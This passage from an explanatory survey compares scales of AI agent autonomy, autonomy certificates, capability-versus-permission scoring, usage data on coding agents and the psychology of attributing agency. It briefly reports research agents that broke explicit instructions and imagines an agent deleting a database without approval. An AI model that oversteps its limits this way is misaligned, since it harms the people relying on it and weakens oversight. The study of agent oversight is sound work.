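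She pairs each level with a kind of disobedience. The warehouse robot, for example, might break through its own fence to remove explosives during a fire. A guide dog can show two levels on one walk. It disobeys at level 2 when it refuses to step into the road, and at level 3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, because it then briefly takes control.

| Level | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mirsky |
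|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Acts only as the principal dictates | Follows a fixed program |
| 1 | User as operator | Does one automated task | Supports what a person is doing |
| 2 | User as collaborator | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks |
| 3 | User as consultant | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control |
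| 4 | User as approver | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Acts alone all the time, but a person can override it |
| 5 | User as observer | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Acts alone in all conditions |
| What sets the level | The part the design gives to the user | How many tasks the agent does alone | Who makes decisions and who can take control |
| Main criterion | Working without direct help | Working without direct help | Working without direct help, and discretion |

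In September 2026, the compendium by Lassiter and Bent presented the first two of these scales alongside two others. Meredith Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The label "consultant" is easy to confuse because it refers to the AI at their level 2 but to the user at level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has four levels, at which the system can only make recommendations, can act if a person approves, can act unless a person stops it, or can act with no human involvement.

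### One coding session on three scales

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop's checkout page has become slow and fix it. She has set up the agent's harness to require her approval for certain commands. The agent shows her a plan without waiting for comments, traces the delay to a database query, rewrites the query and tests the result. It stops for approval twice, before installing a software package and before putting the new version online, because both commands require it. She approves both and does nothing else.

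This is level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the developer only approves consequential actions. It is probably level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because the agent does most of the work but relies on her for the critical decision of whether to change the live shop. It looks like level 2 on Mirsky's scale, because a level 3 agent has to decide for itself when to return control, and here the developer's list determined when it did. Mirsky's example of level 2 is a robot vacuum that cleans a room alone but needs a person to help it avoid new obstacles or to restart it after a pause.

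The same session therefore scores 4, 3 and 2. The first score reflects how little the developer had to do, the second how important her decisions were, and the third who chose when she made them.

If the developer had made no list and the agent had chosen to stop at the same two points, the session would have looked the same to her. The agent's level would rise to 3 on Mirsky's scale but stay the same on the other two.

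Suppose instead that the developer turns approvals off but can still interrupt the agent or send it new instructions. On Mirsky's scale, the session moves from level 2 to level 4, since the agent now acts continuously and a person can override it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it falls somewhere between 4 and 5. The developer no longer approves anything, but she still has more control than the off switch, which is all she would have at level 5.

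Vague wording accounts for some of the disagreement. A second rater might put the original session at level 4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, by treating work on the developer's own copy of the code as the "certain circumstances" in which the agent does everything alone. But even clear wording would not make the three scales agree, because they measure different things. None of them measures how well the work was done, so all three ratings would stay the same if the new query were as slow as the old one.

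### Why hardly any scale grades an agent's own goals

On most of these scales, a coding agent that ignored the checkout page and pursued its own goal would hardly count as a different kind of agent. Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a machine's ability to achieve its goals "as assigned", and Feng and colleagues begin every level with a user's request.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade something close to the third criterion as part of *goal complexity*, which they keep separate from autonomy. An agent at the top level can both generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives. These are quite different abilities, because interpreting a vague objective requires only discretion.

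Mirsky says an agent with full autonomy may generate and revise its goals. The digital agronomist in her example revises its long-term strategies, but it still seems to be running the farm for someone else.

The compendium by Lassiter and Bent also includes a "volition" scale by Chiappetta and Mahari. It runs from 0, for a system that does nothing without a prompt, to 4, for one with lasting "endogenous, self-directed agency". The levels in between are mostly based on initiative. A level 3 system starts multi-step plans independently, which a coding agent may do many times an hour in pursuit of its user's goal.

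One reason for the gap is that some theorists treat having goals of one's own as all or nothing. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, calls such accounts *absolute*, including Luck and d'Inverno's, and calls accounts that allow levels *relative*. Another likely reason is that most scales are for people who want a machine to do a job, and who have little need to distinguish how far machines have goals of their own. Huber's count of the layers between outsiders and an agent's goals shows that a graded measure is possible, but not that it would be a good one.

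### What kind of number a level is

Levels of autonomy form an *ordinal scale*, on which numbers show order but not distance. In a race, for example, the winner may finish an hour ahead of the runner-up, who finishes a second ahead of third place. Huang and colleagues warned that the gaps between successive levels of autonomy might not be equal either. The two-level jump in the coding session shows how much the size of a step depends on the scale.

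Averaging an agent's levels can mislead because it treats the gaps between levels as equal. Suppose agent A does one job at level 1 and another at level 5, while agent B does one at level 2 and the other at level 3. A's average is 3 and B's is 2.5, so A seems more autonomous. But if only the order of the levels matters, they could just as well be numbered 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A's average would then be (1 + 7) ÷ 2 = 4 and B's would be (4 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4.5, which reverses the ranking. Reporting how often an agent works at each level, or its median level over an odd number of jobs, is safer because renumbering the levels doesn't affect either.

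Agents also can't always be ranked when they are compared on more than one dimension. One agent is clearly ahead of another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each agent is higher on some dimension, they are *incomparable*, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they are not equal. Fulfilment avoids this problem because it is a single share.

Suppose agent C scores 4 for independence and 2 for the complexity of its missions, while agent D scores 2 and 4. A weighted average will produce a winner, but the choice of weights decides which. If independence has weight *w* and complexity has weight 1 − *w*, then

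C's score = 4*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 2*w*

D's score = 2*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 − 2*w*

C wins if *w* is more than one half, and D wins if it is less. Huang and colleagues use weighted averages to turn detailed measurements into a score on each axis. They say the three axes could be combined in the same way, but think the resulting index would probably be too simple.

Incomparable pairs are likely to be common. If agents' positions on different dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two agents would lead on both of two dimensions half the time, and on all of four dimensions one time in eight. In practice the dimensions are probably related, since better models tend to be better at many things, so one agent should lead on every dimension more often than this.

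Adding ranks can also create ties that mean little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's *efficacy*, its power to affect its surroundings, from 0 to 5, using a grid that combines its impact with the kind of environment it works in. For any agent that can act at all, the grid gives the same result as a sum. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3. A simulated environment adds nothing, one in which people carry out the agent's suggestions adds 1, and the physical world adds 2.

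A program with complete control of a simulated world therefore gets a 3, as does a robot that can make only minor changes to the real one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the values rough guides and accept that the weights may need to change. But the rankings alone cannot determine how many steps of impact equal one step from simulation towards reality.

### The case against levels

Bradshaw and colleagues included levels of autonomy among their seven myths. They drew on a 2012 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force unanimously considered definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems and urged the department to stop debating them. It argued that a mission consists of many functions, some of which happen at the same time, and that people and computers may divide each one differently from moment to moment. For example,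 a drone has no single level of autonomy if it holds its altitude by itself while following a route its operator chose and sharing the search for a missing person with her.

Bradshaw and colleagues added seven reasons. One is that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", since it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. A machine with low self-sufficiency and high self-directedness also can't be ranked against one with the opposite combination. Another reason is that autonomy depends on context. Machines also create new work for the people who work with them, such as checking what the machine has done, but Bradshaw and colleagues thought that levels encourage people to imagine that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged.

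These are good reasons not to give a whole machine one number. Their other complaints, that levels do not help designers enough and say too little about teamwork, are weaker. A classification can be useful without being a design method. The task force made a similar distinction when it said the levels had served to describe what was happening in a system, and the mistake was to turn them into a roadmap for development.

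### Levels for parts and profiles for wholes

Some researchers had already stopped giving a whole machine a single level. Parasuraman and colleagues had set levels for each function 13 years before Bradshaw and colleagues' article. Barber and her colleagues judged autonomy separately for each goal, so an agent could be at the highest level for one goal and the lowest for another. According to Sanchis, they defined four levels: an agent may carry out another's orders, share decisions with others, plan its own actions, or plan for other agents as well as itself.

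Sanchis divided agents even further. He built a program that moved between computers on a network and collected the names of the people logged in. He counted it as autonomous in movement, because it could choose between ways of moving around the network, but not in perception, where it had no choice. Part of the choice of movement was random, which he thought protected the program from outside command. But choosing at random doesn't help a program govern itself, just as rejecting half of all requests at random wouldn't.

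eVTOL News, an aviation publication, takes this approach to its limit and argues that for any one task autonomy is binary: either the machine has supervision or it does not. This can't be quite right even for a single task. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a computer that needs approval before it acts differs from one that acts unless someone objects within a minute, although both have supervision.

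Each of the drone's three functions can have its own level, but someone would still have to record how those levels change during the mission. Huang and colleagues allow for such changes by distinguishing a machine's nominal level from its level at a given moment. Separate levels also do not show how the functions affect one another. For example, an operator who comes to trust the drone's search less may also start to check its route.

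A *profile* lists an agent's position on several dimensions without combining them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks an agent can do). They drew up profiles for systems including a Waymo driverless car and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. With profiles, nobody has to decide whether AlphaGo is more of an agent than the car. But a regulator who has to permit or forbid something must still turn the profile into a yes-or-no decision.

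### Rules and autonomy certificates

Numbered levels have been most useful in rules. One stated purpose of the driving levels is to settle which systems a law or regulation covers. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have both adopted them, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. A rule for all cars at Level 3 or above needs only the order of the levels, so it works even if the steps between them are unequal, and it requires no averaging.

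Feng and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. An *autonomy certificate* would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, along with an *autonomy case*, an evidence-backed argument that the agent acts at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a tool for changing databases, the certificate would lapse until the body had reviewed the agent again.

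Other developers could read the certificates when they combine agents. A team of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would be waiting for instructions. A team of only level 5 agents might hardly communicate, which would make the team hard to steer or audit.

A lower level would not always mean lower risk. Feng and colleagues imagine a test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level 5 agent passes and a level 4 agent fails, but only because the level 4 agent needs someone to click "approve". If users readily approve, the two agents are about equally risky.

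To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*, which works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a success rate, *T*, that the agent has to reach on a set of tasks.
2. The agent attempts the tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5.
3. If it fails, it tries again with a user who gives only the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approving or rejecting its actions.
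4. The user becomes more involved in each further round, until the agent reaches *T*. The kind of help it needed in that round determines its level.

This procedure fits poorly with their own definition of autonomy as a design decision, because how little help an agent needs to succeed depends heavily on its capability. An agent could move from level 3 to level 5 because its developer gave it a better model or the tester lowered *T*, even if its design gave the user the same role.

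The mismatch matters most for certificates, which are supposed to set an upper limit. In the round without a user, an agent might guess which database to clean up, delete the wrong one and fail. In the next round a user rejects the bad guess, the agent succeeds, and the tester puts it at level 4. But the agent has already shown that it will delete a database without approval, which a level 4 certificate should rule out. Feng and colleagues present the procedure only as a sketch. A test for certificates would also have to check whether the agent stops and waits when nobody answers.

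## What an agent can do, may do and does

Autonomy certificates and assisted evaluations concern different kinds of autonomy. *Capable autonomy* is how far an agent could act successfully without help. *Permitted autonomy* is how far its deployers allow it to act without approval. *Exercised autonomy* is how far it actually acts without help in use. Someone who calls an agent "highly autonomous" could mean any of these.

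The developer with the slow checkout page could change each of them and leave the other two as they were:

| Change | Could do unaided | May do unaided | Does unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the agent a better model, but keeps her list of approvals and goes on assigning small repairs | More | Same | Same |
| She stops requiring approval for new software packages, in a month when no job needs one | Same | More | Same |
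| She keeps the model and the settings, but assigns whole features instead of repairs and interrupts less | Same | Same | More |

An agent working alone can take on tasks it isn't able to complete and do things it isn't allowed to do. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked for days, almost without help, on papers that were beyond their ability, and they broke explicit instructions. A limit on what an agent may do is reliable only if the harness enforces it, for example by blocking a command until the developer approves it. The agent may ignore a limit that is only stated in the prompt.

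### Scoring capability and permission separately

An employee may be able to do a job and still need a manager's approval first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. It gives each system one score for capability and another for permission.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives results when called, with little reasoning | Does a small, bounded task each time a person calls it |
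| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Only advises, and people carry out the advice |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Acts under supervision, if a person approves the action or can reverse or limit its effects |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves each action |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts to changes | Makes and carries out decisions alone under policies that people set beforehand |

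Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits how much permission it can receive. A system at C3, for example, can receive at most A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if it isn't, consider a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

One of the company's systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent passes the work to one agent that locates them, another that reads logs to diagnose the cause and a third that starts a repair job. Each of these agents is only at C3, but Zheng and colleagues place the whole system at C4 because it can break a goal into parts and complete them. The company runs it at A3, since a bad repair job could corrupt other data. Without reassessing the system's capability, the company could also lower it to A2,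 where it would only recommend repairs.

Another system, which helps engineers analyse about 20,000 field reports a year, is at C3 but may only advise. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a mistake in sizing equipment is permanent once the equipment is down a well.

The ceiling does not suit very simple machines. A thermostat would be at C1, so it could have at most A1 and would have to wait for a person to call it, but thermostats run safely all winter on their own. The bottom two permission levels also seem to be in the wrong order, because an agent at A1 may carry out a small task while one at A2 may only give advice. Unlike METR's time horizon, the capability levels are not tied to a success rate. Neither score reflects how a system is used, so a system stays at A3 even if its supervisor approves everything without looking.

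### Who approves, and how far actions reach

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* separates two things that Zheng and colleagues combine in their permission score. Its levels of autonomy, adapted from Feng and colleagues' user roles, depend on who directs and approves the agent's actions. Its levels of *agency* depend on how far those actions can reach:

1. The agent works only on material that someone gives it.
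2. It can also use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as a draft case note.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

An agent that sends official notices, but only when a person triggers each step, has high agency and low autonomy. One that continuously scans new legislation and writes briefings has high autonomy and fairly low agency. Both can be acceptable in a public office, but an agent that files contracts on its own and writes to the official record at every step is much harder to justify.

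Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as independent, but *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* argues that designers need to set them together. People have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent's mistakes, so the agent can reliably do only what its model can handle by itself. The two positions are compatible, because a designer can choose any combination even though some are unwise.

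Who approves an action doesn't affect whether it can be reversed. For example, a manager's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover. Zheng and colleagues' score doesn't separate approval from reversibility. They count saving changes to a code repository as reversible, so a coding agent that saves without asking and one that asks every time can both stay at A3. On the two separate scales, both agents have agency level 4, but the one that doesn't ask has more autonomy.

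The agency scale makes reading look safer than it may be. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can expose secrets merely by reading a file. An agent allowed to read both private files and the web could do serious harm at level 3.

### Reading autonomy from an agent's code

An inspector can learn much about an agent's permissions and reach without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected ten applications this way, all built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems of one or more agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two of the attributes concern the agent's possible impact and three concern oversight.

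| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications scored lower / middle / higher | Agreement between raters (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Sealed off, with limits on internet access, memory or computing power | Has access to the internet and the machine it runs on | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | No limit on how long they interact | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
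| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Users see a dashboard or explanations | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Most scores come from settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three scores. For actions, the raters looked for a line that turns off code execution and gave the application the highest score if that line was missing.

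Three researchers rated each application. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was a respectable 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. Part of the reason may be that eight of the ten applications received the same score for actions, which makes chance agreement more likely. If the individual ratings were split in the same way, two raters would agree by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they actually agreed about 78 per cent of the time. Custom tools also made actions hard to rate, because developers can add abilities that do not appear in AutoGen's own settings.

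The method is inexpensive and cannot cause the harm that a test run might, but it reveals little about exercised autonomy. An agent set to "always" consult its user may carry on after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. An application may have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without consulting anyone. Even an accurate reading of the setting does not show how much the consultation matters. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and think the answer might depend on what the person is approving.

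Some of the ten applications, such as AutoGen Studio, are also platforms on which users build their own agents. Their code shows the range of autonomy a user could give an agent, but not how much a particular user chose to give it.

### Anthropic's records of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines exercised autonomy directly, using records from late 2025 and early 2026. Some records came from interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The rest were 998,481 tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool) from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The company could follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but could not reliably connect customers' tool calls into sessions.

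Anthropic measured the length of each *turn* in Claude Code, from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

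Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a turn consists entirely of producing output, a model that is 2.5 times as fast cuts it from 25 minutes to 10, although the agent does the same work with no more help. Dividing the work among several agents also shortens a turn, while a harder task or slow software tests lengthen it. Anthropic also does not list a pause for approval among the events that end a turn, so a long turn may include many commands that the user had to approve.

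As users gained experience, they used full auto-approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Under full auto-approval, the agent never has to wait for permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

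Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users supervise more. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad command, but under auto-approval she has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Some interruptions may therefore replace refusals. Experienced users may also assign harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent more from the start. Permitted autonomy clearly rose with experience, but the change in exercised autonomy is harder to judge.

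The agent's own questions also limited how long it worked alone. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases); other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13 per cent) and getting approval (11 per cent). These figures do not show whether it stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic notes that product features such as a planning mode may have affected them.

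Anthropic had Claude do much of the scoring. The model judged how complex each task was, why the agent stopped, and, on scales from 1 to 10, how risky and autonomous each tool call was. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. For example, groups of tool calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency scored an average of 7.7 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

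Claude classified 73 per cent of customers' tool calls as showing signs of human involvement. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The turn lengths do not depend on Claude's classifications.

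### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It notes that the longest turns grew steadily, without the jumps one would expect at each new model release if capability alone set their length. Users' growing trust or ambition may therefore have mattered too. But the steady growth does not show that the agent would have succeeded if users had given it longer jobs earlier.

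Anthropic also compares a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. It warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time the tasks take people, and an agent that works seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the gap could disappear for the longest turns. The 45-second median is no better evidence of a gap, since most requests may be small.

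Data from Anthropic's own staff come closer to a test. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, an improvement in the agent itself could explain both changes. A stronger test would give some agents more freedom than others on the same tasks and compare the results.

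Agents can probably do more than they do in practice, but people may have good reasons for this. A 50 per cent chance of success is too low for most jobs, and ExxonMobil deliberately keeps its data-repair system below its capability.

### Usage later in 2026

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, based on almost 18,000 sessions from January to September 2026 by open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that developers kept rose from under 20 per cent in February to over 50 per cent in recent months, a change that turn lengths alone would not reveal.

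The two studies disagree about how often Claude Code asks questions. Baumann and colleagues found that it stopped to ask in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They appear to have counted uses of a special question tool, which would miss questions in ordinary text, whereas Anthropic had a model judge why the agent stopped. The developers they studied are also an unusual group, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from the code repository of the tool used to log them.

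Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. A model also made this classification, and in a test on 100 prompts its labels for whether a user was objecting matched the human labels only 79 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. The company used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it.

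A typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. The model rated expertise partly by how precise a user's directions were, so an agent may take more actions on its own for users who leave it fewer decisions.

Data from OpenAI are better evidence than turn lengths that how people use agents depends on more than the agents' capability. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared how much text different groups generated with Codex, OpenAI's agent, and with the ChatGPT chatbot. Codex accounted for 99.8 per cent of the output among OpenAI's own workers, 63.3 per cent among outside organisations and 16.5 per cent among individual users. They argue that if only the models' ability mattered, usage should be similar wherever the same model is available. OpenAI's workers know the tools well and face no limits on how much they use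 them, which helps to explain the gap. The comparison does not measure how much help people gave the agent.

People are also giving agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6 per cent of sampled users had done so. However, a model estimated the hours, and the sample was 0.1 per cent of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their queries. The agents also may not have finished these tasks, or may have needed help to do so.

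More than 10 per cent of users ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week. If three agents each work for 20 minutes at the same time, the user gets an hour of work even though no turn lasts longer than that. She can hardly watch all three closely.

### Approval without review

How much autonomy an agent gets depends on who is using it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. The survey was meant to use Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but pilot participants found these hard to interpret, so it used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained 2.1 per cent.

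The survey also suggests that an agent's formal permissions are a poor guide to how closely people check its actions. Sixty-four per cent of the developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among the others. If the developer with the checkout page approves a command without reading it, the agent's permissions and the logged approval are the same as if she had checked it.

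Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, so they were not compensating with extra care. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. These findings are based on developers' own accounts, and some may not have wanted to admit how little they check.

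## How people attribute autonomy to what they watch

A developer who approves an agent's commands without reading them relies on an impression of what the agent can do alone. People readily form such impressions, and not only of capable machines. Psychologists have studied the cues behind these impressions since the 1940s, when two researchers made a film using pieces of cardboard.

### Two triangles and a disc

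Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a door-like flap. They made the film by moving the shapes a short distance on a glass plate between exposures, so none of the shapes moved by itself.

They asked 34 students simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. The other student used only geometrical terms until near the end, when she called the large triangle "he".

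Another 36 students were told to treat the shapes as people and answer ten questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, or in similar words, and half said that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. This agreement suggests that the movements determined much of the story. Only the first group, however, is evidence that students see the shapes as people without being told to. A further 44 students watched the film backwards under similar instructions. Nearly all described human actions too, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner about to be killed, and in another it was a father arguing with his wife.

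For autonomy, the most useful part of the study is its analysis of why viewers see one thing rather than another as the source of a movement. When a triangle and the door moved together, every viewer saw the triangle pushing or pulling the door. A door dragging a triangle would have looked the same, but the viewers had seen the triangles and the disc move alone elsewhere in the film, and had never seen the door do so. Heider and Simmel thought that if the door had moved alone and the triangle had not, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle.

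Timing matters more in a collision. The large triangle moves up to the small one and stops, and the small one moves off in the same direction, so viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. If the film runs backwards, they see the small one hit the large one.

When one shape follows another without touching it, the shape behind may be causing the movement by chasing, or the shape in front may be causing it by leading. Viewers have to rely on the rest of the story to decide which is the source. Those who saw the film forwards had already watched the large triangle win a fight, and almost all of them said that it chased the other two shapes around the house. Among those who saw it backwards, only nine clearly named a source for this scene. Four said that the small triangle and the disc chased the large triangle, and five said that the large triangle led them.

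Observers judge whether a thing moves by itself partly from its past behavior. So someone who saw a robot drive itself in the morning may well assume that it is still driving itself in the afternoon, even if an operator is now steering it.

### One dot and its surroundings

Much simpler displays can have a similar effect. In a 2000 experiment, people watched a single "particle", as if through a microscope, and rated it from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive). The particle changed speed and direction only once. The more it sped up and the more sharply it turned, the more alive it seemed. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) later extended this experiment in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*.

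A likely explanation is that a rolling ball can slow down without help but needs a push to speed up or turn. If observers see nothing that could have pushed the particle, they look for a source of movement inside it. This would explain why surroundings matter. When a dot changed course just as it reached a stationary rectangle, observers tended not to see the change as intentional, even if the dot left at an angle that an ordinary collision would not produce.

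Tremoulet and Feldman found in 2006 that an object's surroundings could strengthen or weaken the impression that it was alive. Objects that seemed more alive also seemed to act more intentionally. They concluded that seeing a thing as alive involves, and may even require, attributing some minimal mental capacity to it.

These ratings measure something close to autonomy but not identical to it, since a robot vacuum can clean a flat unaided without being alive. *An Investigation into the Motion Cues* reports that the impression of life also comes in degrees and depends partly on the observer's habits. People who read only English judged an object moving left to right to be faster and more alive than one moving right to left at the same speed. People who also read a language written from right to left did not.

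Infants distinguish things that can start a movement from things that can't. Kominsky (2022) reports in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* that by seven to ten months, infants who see an inanimate object fly out from behind a screen expect to find a hand there. Infants also treat a thing as an agent if it responds in turn to someone. Beier and Carey (2013) concluded that they do this in two separate ways, one for things that respond to the infant and another, more sensitive to context, for exchanges the infant only watches.

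### When the observer has the controls

Sometimes the observer also makes the object move. In *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects*, Barrett and Johnson (2003) replaced the usual screen with a hands-on puzzle in which an electromagnet moved marbles along odd-looking paths. Participants who did not control the magnet attributed more agency to the marbles than those who did.

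Participants who worked the magnet already knew why the marbles moved, so they did not need to look for a cause in the marbles themselves. But they had both control and knowledge of the cause, so either could have made the difference. Knowledge without control seems to be enough, because Lopez-Mobilia (2015), in *Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot*, found that children attributed fewer mental properties to a robot when another person appeared to control it through a cable.

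### Working back from a path to a goal

Cues such as a sudden turn suggest that a thing is an agent. To work out what it is trying to do, an observer needs to consider its surroundings as well as its movements. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by running a model of planning in reverse. Planning starts with a goal and produces a path, whereas *inverse planning* starts with the path and infers the goal:

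1. The observer assumes that the agent has a goal and knows the layout of its surroundings. Every step costs the agent something until it arrives. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a step north, south, east or west costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs 1.
2. For each possible goal, the observer considers which route would cost the agent least.
3. The observer allows for mistakes, so the agent probably takes the cheapest route but may take another.
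4. The observer estimates how probable the actual path would be under each goal.
5. The observer combines these probabilities with how likely each goal seemed beforehand.

The last two steps are an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction in a corridor, and an observer thinks it is going either to its charger or to the lift. If it makes few mistakes, the chance that it turns left is

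e^(−*βL*) ÷ (e^(−*βL*) + e^(−*βR*)),

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of steps to its destination by the left and right passages, and *β* is how reliably it picks the shorter route. The last column of the table uses *β* = 1.

| Destination | Steps if it turns left | Steps if it turns right | Chance of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Lift | 7 | 5 | 0.12 |

The robot turns left. If the observer thought both destinations equally likely, the probability that the robot is going to the charger rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the observer knew that the robot's battery was nearly full and gave the charger a probability of only 0.2, that probability rises to 0.65.

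The same turn can also give an observer no evidence of where the robot is going. If boxes block the right-hand passage, the robot has to turn left whatever its destination, and if *β* is 0, it chooses at random.

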